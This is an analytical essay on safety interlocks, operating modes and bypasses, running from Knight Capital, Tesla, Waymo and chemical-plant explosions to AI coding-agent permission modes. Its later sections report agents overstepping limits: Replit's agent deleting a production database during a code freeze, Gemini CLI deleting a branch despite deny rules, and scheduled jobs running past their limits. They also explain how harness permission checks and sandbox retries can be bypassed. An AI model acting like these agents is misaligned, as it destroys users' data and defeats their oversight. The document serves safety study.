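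The router took a customer's order, known as the parent order, and filled it by sending smaller child orders to the market. An old function named Power Peg had once done this, with a counter that stopped it when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, nothing in the function would stop it once an order was full.

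In 2012, Knight wrote new code to join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had formerly activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, so it assumed "yes" would have only one meaning. But a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. As a result, "yes" started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, an ambiguity like that of "33" on the A320's descent dial.

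The eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. No control compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading.

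The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left Power Peg on those servers as well, while orders carrying the flag kept arriving. Going back to the previous version is a standard and usually sensible response to a bad release, but this old version was safe only as long as nobody set the flag.

### Outside the domain: Tesla Autopilot

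Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that Autosteer is for use on controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or cross traffic, unless it is working with a separate feature for city streets. The designers therefore assumed that the car would be on a certain type of road and that the driver would be attentive.

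These assumptions could fail even if nothing changed, because drivers could engage Autosteer on other roads. The software ran some checks before engaging but did not strictly require a controlled-access highway. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Tesla traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a truck that was turning across its path. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an analysis by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), includes this crash as an example.

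The NTSB, the safety board that investigated the *Royal Majesty*, had already listed operating domains as a safety issue after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash involving a truck.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. The remaining 467 fall into three groups, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024):

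- In 211 crashes, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these were fatal.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet surfaces.
- In 111, the driver's steering switched Autosteer off, apparently by accident, and the car left the road.

Not all 467 crashes should be counted as out-of-context activation. NHTSA defined only the low-grip group by its setting, and described use on low-grip roads as outside Tesla's recommendations. The crashes in which drivers accidentally switched off the automated steering look more like mode confusion, because cruise control stayed on. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. The frontal collisions are mainly evidence of inattention, whatever road they occurred on. The totals also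 can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla does not learn of every crash.

Tesla described the driver as the operator of the car, responsible for its movement. The regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for such a capable system, and that the resulting misuse was foreseeable. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA has the better argument, because a limit that exists only in the instructions depends on drivers to follow it, and a company with two million cars on the road can expect some drivers to ignore it.

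The update added more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers use Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. It did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was meant for, so *A* remained wider than *D*. In April 2024, after 20 more crashes and its own tests of updated cars, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). One concern was that part of the fix was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as updated, or about 99%, but this figure does not measure how well the update works.

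### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to notice when a road is unsuitable. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also mentions a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

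The company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. It had already recalled more than 3,800 cars to try to fix the problem after its cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, as ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports.

The freeway was inside the cars' operating domain while it was open, but the stretch that a crew closed no longer was. A map of permitted roads can't show such a closure by itself, so either the car has to recognize it through environment detection or someone has to tell the car. California has begun to provide for such warnings. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can declare temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if they are already inside.

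The freeway ban is a less targeted remedy. Until Waymo corrects the problems, it removes every freeway from *A*, including the open ones where the cars may have been driving well. That loss is reasonable while nobody can rely on the cars to recognize a closure, because a car that enters one could hit construction crews working on foot.

### Agents that outlast their task

An AI agent can do a job properly and then keep doing it after the job is no longer needed. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a database migration every hour and restart any server that has stopped. The activation condition is the time of day, so if the migration finishes on Friday, the agent still runs on Saturday and may restart a server that an engineer shut down on purpose.

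The Patriot battery was still needed, but it had become less accurate. The agent in this example may be as accurate as ever, so a performance check would not detect that its task is no longer open. The operating domain therefore has to require that the task is still open, and the activation condition has to test for this.

Meeting assistants have a similar weakness. In September 2024, an engineer named Alex Bilzerian reported that a venture capital firm had used Otter, an AI transcription service, to record a video call with him, and that Otter then emailed him a transcript that included hours of the investors' private conversation after the call. By his account, Otter kept recording after the meeting ended while he was still on the list to receive the transcript, and either problem alone would have done little harm. This is one participant's account, and it doesn't establish which setting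 kept the recorder on.

The SEC's order describes a better-documented case, though it did not involve AI. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still using the test data to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. It did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders, and ten months later Power Peg sent them.

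Researchers have started to classify this kind of failure in AI agents. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists continuing to act after completing a task or using up a budget as a failure. It also lists reusing an old authorization without checking that it still holds and failing to revoke temporary access, both of which make the first failure more dangerous. The accompanying benchmark has 1,000 agent runs with an average of 49 tool calls each. The runs are synthetic, so they don't measure how often deployed agents keep acting after their tasks end.

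An expiry date on each scheduled job would prevent some of these failures with little effort, but it is imprecise because a task can end early or overrun. Checking whether the task is still open before each run is better, provided that somebody records when it ends. Temporary access should also end with the task, so that a forgotten job can do less damage.

### Are these ordinary specification errors?

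A software engineer might object that these failures are a familiar kind of error, in which programmers implement an incomplete specification and the system fails. The Ariane board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the inertial reference software.

The objection that these cases are specification errors is true by definition if the term covers any failure to make the activation condition fit the operating domain, and it then gives little help in finding the next case. The term fits these cases badly if it means a requirement that was wrong for its intended setting. The Patriot's clock was accurate enough for a few hours' use. Knight's new code worked on the seven servers that had it. Tesla's documents named the right kind of road, but the software did not restrict use to those roads.

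Ariane is the least clear-cut case. The alignment requirement had been useful on the earlier rockets, but the Board doubted that the function should have run after liftoff even on those. Within months, Le Lann (1996) disputed the Board's diagnosis in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. He argued that the project had failed to capture the requirements of the whole rocket and its environment, and that the software was not the real cause.

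The operating-domain view is most useful for deciding when to review a function. Engineers normally review a function when they change its code. In these cases, the dangerous change was a new rocket, a longer deployment, a reused flag or a different road, and none of these required anyone to edit the function that failed. Checking where each activation condition could now be met would have required engineers to review both the alignment function and Power Peg, which a review of only edited code would have skipped.

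This view can be as circular as inferring lost mode awareness from a crew's error. After an accident, anyone can redraw *D* to exclude the setting where it happened, then explain the accident by saying that the system was outside its domain. The explanation is informative only if someone stated the limit beforehand. Tesla had done so. The Patriot's designers expected short deployments, but nobody gave the crews a limit in hours. The specification of Ariane's inertial system listed no operating restrictions, so the engineers who reused it had nothing to compare with the new flight path. The Board wanted it to be mandatory to declare such restrictions for every mission-critical device.

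## Operating states, interlocks and bypasses in process plants

Engineers in chemical plants often build an operating restriction into the equipment as well as writing it down. They use an *interlock*, a device or rule that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. An interlock narrows *A*, the settings in which a function can run, to match *D*, its operating domain. But operators can't start, test or repair some equipment with every interlock active, so plants also have *bypasses*, which deliberately, and normally temporarily, disable an interlock or alarm. A bypass widens *A* again while it is active.

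### Modes of a loop, a unit and a safety system

The control loop is the smallest part of a plant with its own modes. It usually consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve's position. In automatic mode, the operator enters a target, called a set point, and the controller moves the valve to keep the measurement at that value. In cascade mode, another controller supplies the set point. For example, a temperature controller may supply the set point for a steam-flow controller.

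An operator who enters a new set point while the loop is in manual will not move the valve, much as the 737 pilots got no response when they set a target without engaging a mode. The result can be worse if the operator wrongly thinks the loop is in automatic and walks away from a tank, because no controller is keeping it from overflowing.

A process unit, the equipment for one stage of production, has modes too. The OPC Foundation's *Annex F System State (Informative)*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, gives an example with six modes: operating, starting up, shutting down, shut down, out of service and maintenance. Units that work in batches also go through steps such as filling, heating and cleaning, so two identical reactors can be in different states.

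Each safeguard in the plant's safety system is also either in service or bypassed. This mode is the hardest to notice because bypassing an interlock changes no temperature or pressure, so the plant looks normal until the interlock is needed.

Whether an action is safe depends on these modes. Opening a reactor's bottom valve during cleaning lets out dirty water, but opening it during a reaction can release flammable chemicals under pressure. Similarly, a low-level alarm is useful on a tank supplying a pump but meaningless on one that a crew has emptied for repair.

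### Why people bypass interlocks

An interlock needs a sensor, some logic and something to act on, such as a valve or a motor. A permissive interlock prevents an action until a condition is true. A reactive one acts when a measurement crosses a limit, for instance by stopping a pump when the flow through it falls too low.

A limit that suits normal running may be impossible to meet during start-up. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the example of a low-flow interlock that can stop a pump at start-up, before the flow builds up. Maintenance creates similar conflicts. A technician testing a sensor may have to simulate a reading that would shut the plant down, and a manager may want to keep producing while someone replaces a failed instrument.

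These reasons are legitimate, but they arise when staff are busiest. AIChE warns that time pressure on the people who authorize bypasses can lead to a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. A plant with an interlock off usually keeps running well, which reinforces that mindset.

### Formosa Plastics, 2004

On April 23, 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and seriously injured three. The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable. This account comes from *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The operator who apparently opened the wrong valve died, so investigators inferred his actions from the positions of valves and hoses.

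At about 10:30 p.m., workers were cleaning reactor D306, while every other reactor in that part of the plant was making PVC. To clean a reactor, an operator washed its walls, then opened a bottom valve and a drain valve on the lower level to let the water out. The operator seems to have gone by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position as D306 but in a different group of four reactors.

The bottom valve on D310 would not open, because an interlock held it closed whenever the pressure in the reactor was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi). Plant staff later estimated the pressure at about 70 psi. The operator probably believed that he was at D306 and that the valve was faulty. He disconnected the valve's air hoses and attached an emergency air hose, which opened the valve regardless of the pressure. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped.

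He had taken the right action for a reactor that was being cleaned, but this one was in the middle of a reaction. Labels on the control panels gave each reactor's number, and lamps showed the valve positions, but nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was running. Operators there did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to check.

The interlock worked, but a valve that won't open looks the same whether an interlock is holding it shut or it has jammed. Like the pilots in the MIT experiment, this operator seems to have settled on a cause that fitted the mode he thought was active. A pressure reading beside the valve switch could have shown him why the valve wouldn't open.

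The plant had the emergency hose because high pressure could also be a reason to open the valve. If a reactor overheated and other measures failed, operators were to connect it to an empty reactor through the bottom valve to lower the pressure. The interlock would have prevented this, so the previous owner, Borden Chemical, added the bypass. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), advises against designs like this, in which one hazard requires a valve to close and another requires it to open.

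Operators needed a supervisor's permission to use the hose, but the supervisor did not have to be there. In 1992, a hazard review recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the emergency air supply require a supervisor's key. The company never made either change. After Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it eliminated the group leader in each area, which left one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

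Nobody else knew about the bypass that night. Operators on the upper level saw the pressure in D310 falling and tried to slow the release by venting the reactor. They were still at the controls when the vapor ignited, two and a half to five minutes after the release began.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Operators at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassed an interlock on a vessel that exploded on August 28, 2008. Some of them had done the same during earlier start-ups without an accident. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains why this start-up went wrong.

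The vessel, called the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, a toxic insecticide, so that the plant could burn the remaining solvent as boiler fuel. Methomyl releases heat as it decomposes. Operators were supposed to fill the treater to about 30% with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before feeding in any waste. The methomyl would then decompose as it arrived, whereas in a cold vessel it could accumulate and later decompose all at once.

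Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the temperature, pressure and circulation were right. But more than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. Heat from the first methomyl to enter then brought the solvent up to temperature.

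This workaround had an unwritten operating domain. It was safe only if the treater already held hot solvent and the waste contained a normal amount of methomyl. Neither was true in August 2008, when the plant was restarting with a new control system and a new treater. The staff had skipped the solvent fill. Equipment faults elsewhere had upset the mix of solvents, so methomyl that should have crystallized stayed dissolved, and the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the normal level of about 22%.

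Operators found no crystals and concluded that the unit had not made any methomyl. Laboratory samples showed otherwise, but nobody acted on the results.

| Time on August 28 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:00 a.m. | An operator opens the feed valve by hand. The treater is unheated and nearly empty, and the temperature and circulation interlocks are bypassed. |
| 6:00 a.m. | The shift changes. The night crew does not mention that the treater is filling. |
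| 6:14 p.m. | An operator starts the circulation pump. The treater is about 30% full, at 60–65°C. |
| 6:38 p.m. | The temperature begins to rise steadily, by about 0.6 degrees a minute. |
| 10:21 p.m. | Circulation stops. Within three minutes, the temperature reaches 141°C. |
| About 10:25 p.m. | A high-pressure alarm sounds, and two operators go to check the vent pipe. |
| 10:33 p.m. | The treater explodes. |

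Both operators who went to check the vent died, one of them 41 days later. The county advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

The bypass was deliberate, but mode confusion made it more dangerous. An operator on the day shift thought the treater was not yet in use, so he did not take the sample that would probably have revealed the methomyl. That evening, the operator at the control screens saw the temperature rising as he expected during a start-up, which strengthened his mistaken belief that the heater was working. A closed valve was keeping steam out of the heater, and the heat came from decomposing methomyl.

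Circulation stopped because of an uncommanded mode change. When the temperature control switched from heating to cooling, a programming error made it close the valves to both the heater and the cooler. The CSB concluded that this did not cause the explosion, because the cooler could not have removed enough heat by then.

### Current rules for bypasses

The main international standard for safety systems in process plants is IEC 61511, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission as *Functional safety* (2017). Its clauses on bypasses appear in Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper from Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software. The table compares these clauses with weaknesses at the two plants.

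| Practice | What IEC 61511 provides | Weakness at Formosa or Bayer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Key locks, passwords or similar protection for bypass switches, with management controls | At Formosa, any operator could attach the emergency hose. |
| Visible indication | Critical safety information on the operator's display, which may include active bypasses | Formosa's operators on the upper level did not know about the bypass. |
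| Compensating measures | A hazard analysis showing that other measures reduce the risk enough to keep running | Bayer's operators fed waste into the treater without hot solvent or the required samples. |
| Time limit | A maximum time in bypass, which the operator must know | At Bayer, programmers left the circulation interlock bypassed. |
| Restoration check | Instructions on what to do before removing the bypass | At Formosa, wooden blocks that disabled the fire sprays for maintenance could be left in place afterwards. |

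The standard requires plants to tell operators the maximum time a bypass may last, but a note only suggests that designers consider enforcing that limit automatically. Unless a plant does so, a bypass can outlast its limit if nobody remembers to remove it. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats the standard as good practice, but its *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* notes that the standard does not cover safeguards that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less.

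Passwords and key switches protect a safety system only if people use them. Bypassing Bayer's safety interlocks required a password, but supervisors often stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome interlocks during start-up. In the 2017 Triton cyberattack on an industrial plant, the attackers could reprogram a safety controller because someone had left its key switch in the programming position.

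After the Illiopolis explosion, three other Formosa plants began requiring each bypass to have a written permit signed by a manager, alternative safeguards, and a new evaluation every 24 hours. Chevron prohibits bypassing critical protections to maintain production during an upset, and requires the number of simultaneous bypasses to be kept to a minimum. The *Temporary Interlock Bypass Program* (2018) recommends keeping a log of longer bypasses and having the plant manager review it at least weekly. It also warns that miscommunication becomes more likely when a bypass spans several shifts.

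CCPS recommends automating predictable start-up bypasses. The control system checks that the required conditions hold, disables the interlock, and restores it after a set time. Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protection Standard* exempts start-up overrides that end automatically in this way. That seems reasonable for a pump that needs a short time to build flow. A timer is less suitable for a start-up of unpredictable length, because it may restore the interlock while the process is still outside its limits and shut the plant down. Schneider's software addresses this by preventing an operator from removing a bypass when doing so could trip the plant.

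### Alarms that change with the plant's state

Alarms need similar treatment, since a limit that is right in one state can be wrong in another. The American standard on alarms is ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the current version in 2016. In *Applying alarm management*, Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe how a control system can change alarm limits, and which alarms are active, to suit the current operating state or batch step. One of their examples is a purified-water system that runs a hot sanitization cycle every night. A temperature that is normal during that cycle might well call for an alarm at other times.

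Fixed limits trigger alarms that mean nothing in some operating states. Siemens' white paper on the standard, *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), lists state-dependent limits among the reasons some alarms stay on for more than 24 hours. Operators who see the same irrelevant alarm every day have good reason to start ignoring it.

An operator can shelve an alarm, which silences it temporarily, or designers can program the system to suppress it in certain operating states. The OPC Foundation's alarm model treats shelving and suppression as separate states. The distinction is useful because an operator who shelves an alarm knows about it but may not know when the system has suppressed one.

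Automatic suppression also depends on the system having the right state. The day shift at Bayer believed the treater was out of service while it was filling. If the control system had listed it that way, it might have suppressed the pressure alarm that sounded eight minutes before the explosion. Designers can reduce this risk by checking the listed state against measurements, since an out-of-service vessel should not be filling. Alford and colleagues recommend reserving these methods for situations that need them, because they add complexity and cost.

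### An owner, an expiry and a visible sign

The cockpit studies mostly concern modes that last minutes or hours, with the same pilots present throughout. A bypass can outlast the shift of the person who set it and endanger people on another floor. It is an elevated state, meaning that a normal safeguard is off, as when an AI agent runs without approval prompts. Calling out mode changes would help less here because the people who most need to know may be in another room or not yet at work.

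Someone therefore has to be responsible for a bypass and hand that responsibility over when they leave. At Bayer, operators had bypassed one interlock and programmers had left another bypassed, and the investigation describes no one responsible for restoring both. The night crew left about two hours after opening the feed valve. If one of them had been required to hand the bypass over to someone on the day shift, the day shift would have learned that the treater was filling.

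A bypass also needs an expiry, because operators get no reminder from the process to end it. A bypassed interlock has no effect on the readings until the moment it should have acted, whereas an aircraft in the wrong vertical mode soon reaches the wrong altitude. The expiry has to be short enough for the hazard. The Bayer treater exploded about eighteen and a half hours after the feed began, so even a check every 24 hours could have come too late, and a weekly review certainly would have. If the bypass had expired at the end of each shift, or at the end of the start-up step that required it, someone would have had to reconsider it before the circulation pump started.

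The sign has to be visible where people act on it. At Formosa, that was the upper level, where operators were trying to stop a release without knowing its cause. The plant's gas detection system had a similar weakness, because a toggle switch could disable it and only the switch's position showed that it was off.

A visible sign of a bypass mainly helps people who don't know about it. Bayer's new control system showed the status of every safety interlock on a color-coded screen, and operators bypassed the temperature interlock anyway.

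### When people work around the rules

Rules about permission had already failed at Illiopolis about 60 days before the explosion, when an operator used the emergency hose without authorization and emptied a running reactor by mistake. Managers retrained the operators and set a deadline of April 1 to redesign the bypass. Staff met several times but had still not agreed on a design when D310 exploded. The CSB could not establish whether the operator on duty that night had received the training.

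Physical locks did not solve the problem either. Formosa's plant in Delaware City put two locks on each reactor's bottom valve and gave the keys to two people, the cleaning operator and the control room operator. In May 2005, the control room operator handed over the second key. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second key did not work as a second check because company policy required the control room operator to hand it over without leaving the control room, so that operator could not see which reactor it would open or verify that reactor's state.

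The CSB investigates accidents, so its reports don't show how often bypass rules work. Still, operators at three Formosa plants emptied running reactors by mistake four times in just under two years, a pattern that is hard to attribute to one person's carelessness. The CSB believed that a site-wide bypass policy, combined with physical control over the emergency hoses, would probably have prevented the fatal accident. I think the physical control matters more, since the existing procedure already prohibited what the operator did.

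Stricter enforcement can fail when people can't do their job with the interlock on. Bayer's heater reached only 130°C, so if Bayer had locked the temperature interlock, operators could not have started the treater and would have had a strong incentive to find another way around the interlock. It is better to remove the need for the bypass. AIChE recommends choosing safeguards that do not normally need bypassing for start-up, which for Bayer could have meant a heater that reached 135°C.

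The team that analyzed the unit's hazards in 2005 did not recommend fixing the heater, apparently because it did not know about the problem. It assumed that operators followed the written procedure and that the interlocks were active in every operating mode. A log of each bypass and the reason for it could have shown the team that both assumptions were wrong.

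## Permission states in AI agents and how they are misread

A coding agent's permission mode can restrict actions, as an industrial plant's interlocks do, or lift those restrictions, as its bypasses do. The user can often switch from a cautious mode to a permissive one by pressing one key, and doesn't need a permit, a supervisor's approval or an expiry time to do so.

### How one command reaches the disk

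Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the model proposes `rm notes.md`, which would delete a file in the project folder. The model has already read the request, the earlier conversation and the project's written notes. Any limits in that text are soft instructions, so they can't block the command.

The harness then checks the proposal. For programs built on its developer kit, Anthropic gives this order:

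1. Hooks, which are small programs that the user or developer has installed, can refuse the command.
2. Deny rules refuse any command they match, whatever the mode.
3. Ask rules send any command they match to a person.
4. The permission mode approves the command, refuses it or passes it on.
5. Allow rules approve most commands they match.
6. If no earlier step has decided, the harness calls a function that the developer wrote, which can show someone an approval prompt.

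A command that an early step approves never reaches the later ones, so a safety check that a developer puts in the last step may rarely run. The list of allowed tools only approves those tools in advance and doesn't exclude the others. If a developer lists only the file-reading tool and turns on bypass mode, the agent can also write files and run shell commands, even though the developer might expect it only to read.

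If no hook or rule matches, the result depends on the mode. The table shows what happens to `rm notes.md` in a terminal session. The *classifier* is a second model that reviews commands in place of the user.

| Label in the status bar | Name in the settings | What happens to the command |
|---|---|---|
| manual mode on | `default` | The user gets a prompt. |
| accept edits on | `acceptEdits` | The command runs. |
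| plan mode on | `plan` | The classifier reviews it or the user gets a prompt, unless bypass mode is also available. |
| bypass permissions on | `bypassPermissions` | The command runs. |
| auto mode on | `auto` | The classifier reviews it and either lets it run or blocks it. |
| don't ask on | `dontAsk` | The harness refuses it. |

Two of these labels could easily mislead. "Accept edits" also covers deleting and moving files inside the project folder. In "Don't ask" mode, the harness refuses anything it would otherwise have asked about, though the label sounds like permission to go ahead. The status bar marks this mode with the same double arrow as bypass mode, which permits almost everything.

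A command that passes the permission checks runs. If the user has turned on the sandbox, the operating system limits which files the command can change. But by default, the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule or bypass mode can approve the retry without prompting the user.

In Claude Code, some of the user's answers affect more than the current command. The approval prompt includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves a single command and changes the mode for the commands that follow. Claude Code also saves the user's acceptance of the warning about bypass mode, so the warning normally doesn't appear in later sessions.

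### One key and a changing cycle

In the terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to cycle through modes. From manual mode, the usual order is accept edits, plan, auto and back to manual. If the user made bypass mode available at launch, it comes between plan and auto. Someone who has learned that three presses lead from manual to auto would then land in bypass mode, and would have to read the status bar to notice.

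Shift+Tab also approves a finished plan when the agent presents one for approval, and the agent then starts editing. A user who wants to leave plan mode without approving the plan has to press Escape first. Users of early text editors were prone to the same kind of mode error.

The cautious mode is called "manual" on screen and `default` in the settings. Sessions used to start in this mode, but recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A user who tells a colleague "I left it on default" could therefore mean either mode.

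Claude Code also makes uncommanded mode changes. If auto mode isn't available, a session that should have started in auto mode starts in manual mode instead. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the harness goes back to prompting the user. In a program built on the developer kit, switching to a model that auto mode doesn't support moves the session to `default`, and switching the model back doesn't restore auto mode.

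These changes add oversight, so the most likely problem is that a job stalls while waiting for someone to approve a command. The return to auto mode is riskier. After repeated blocks, approving one prompted action also resumes auto mode, which a user who meant to approve only that action may not expect.

Users can't change the mode by asking the model, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes. The request goes to the model, but the harness controls the mode. Users type both the task and their limits on it into the same text box, so a typed limit can easily seem like a setting. A cockpit has no equivalent, because pilots don't set the autopilot by talking to it.

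### Thirty cases in which control broke down

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examined what people relied on when they let a coding agent act without asking, and why that reliance failed. Yan searched GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about software, and found 1,161 on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A script ranked them by how much they revealed about control. Yan screened 106 of them for inclusion, 16 from an earlier search and the 90 highest-ranked of the rest.

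Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from the 28 reports that qualified. Of these episodes, 14 involved Claude Code, 12 Codex and four Gemini CLI. Each had to include both a clear expectation about control and either an action or a change in the agent's control state that had real consequences. Yan compared the limit the user relied on in each episode with what the software enforced, and the differences fell into four groups.

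| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Unclear enforcement:** the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off a user's hooks and project permissions for three days. |
| **Soft instruction treated as hard:** the user relied on written words as if code enforced them | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes. |
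| **Unseen capability:** the user didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address appeared in ten saved code changes. |
| **Broken hard control:** the user understood the control correctly, and it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI deleted a code branch despite a rule against it. |

One Claude Code user kept safety rules in subfolders, a documented feature, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. In auto mode, the agent was told to prefer shell commands, which didn't load the rules. Nothing on the screen showed that the mode had changed which rules the model read. One command put an invisible character into a file, and the corrupted file had reached the user's backups by the time anyone noticed, days later.

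The user in the Gemini CLI case had set up the deny rules correctly, and the tool listed 14 of them as active. The agent still deleted the branch twice, because the software had loaded the rules without applying them to shell commands. In another case, a Codex user excluded certain variables from the agent's shell, but a cached copy of the shell's settings restored them. The third control that failed was a limit of 17 runs on a scheduled Codex job. The job ran 116 times, according to a count based only on the user's own review of the logs.

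Codex Desktop has one setting for what the agent can access and another for when it asks for approval. For users who chose full access and "never ask", the app refused deletions they had explicitly authorized, and its only explanation was "blocked by policy". They couldn't approve the deletions because they had turned approval off. One user reverse-engineered the app and found that it saved a mode for each host, which overrode the setting shown on the screen.

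Most of the 17 unclear cases fit a problem that Degani and colleagues described in 1995, in which operators correctly identify the current mode but don't know how the system behaves in it. A brighter status bar would not have helped the user whose rules failed to load. Yan recommends that interfaces show which actions a permission covers and which component enforces it, but has not tested this recommendation.

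### When users noticed, and what they could do

No user reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five after it but before it had further effects, and 16 only after damage had occurred. The lack of earlier detections is partly a result of Yan's selection rule. A user who stopped a bad command in time would usually have had no consequences to report, so the case would not have qualified.

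The 16 late discoveries are more informative because the study could have included users who noticed sooner. In 13 of the 30 episodes, the action could not have been undone or could have affected credentials, outside services or production systems.

Users fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and tried but failed in eight. They did not try to intervene in five, and the record is unclear in three. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command that reverted the files without checking for unsaved work.

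Even after the agent had stopped, users could be unsure what it had already done. After two restarts, one Codex user found that a finished conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had returned with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it because doing so might have repeated work that had real effects.

The study can't show how often such failures happen or which product is safest. Yan chose cases that would be informative, and the ranking favored well-documented incidents. Each batch of 30 reports still turned up new technical causes, so the study may have missed some kinds of failure. One person coded every episode, with an AI assistant suggesting categories, and did not do a planned consistency check. For 12 of the 30 episodes, the only evidence for the cause is the user's account.

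A second coder could reasonably decide that some of the 17 controls classed as unclear had simply failed. Even if that coder reclassified five of them, unclear controls would still outnumber broken ones by 12 to 8. This result applies only to these reports, and a different sample could have a different balance.

### Replit's freeze was made of words

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a system. The term covers both a mode with a hard control behind it, where the system refuses changes until someone lifts the freeze, and a soft instruction, where a team only agrees not to make changes.

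In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He told the agent to stop making changes, but on the ninth day of the project it deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Fortune (2025) described this "code and action freeze" as a protective measure, which makes it sound like a setting that should have blocked the command.

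Nothing in Replit's platform enforced the code freeze. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's design made a true freeze impossible. After another failed attempt on July 20, Lemkin came to the same view, writing that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he wrote this. Repeating an instruction may make a model more likely to follow it, but it doesn't make the instruction a hard control.

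Lemkin also had not realized that the preview and development work used the same database as the live app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which he said should never be possible. The incident combined mode confusion with out-of-context activation.

The first-hand accounts don't support the explanation a long session might suggest, that context compaction had removed the freeze from what the model could read. SaaStr, Lemkin's quoted posts and Masad's post don't mention compaction. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces messages in which the agent cited a rule in the project notes against making changes without explicit permission. It also wrote that it had expected the command to be safe because a database tool had reported "No changes detected".

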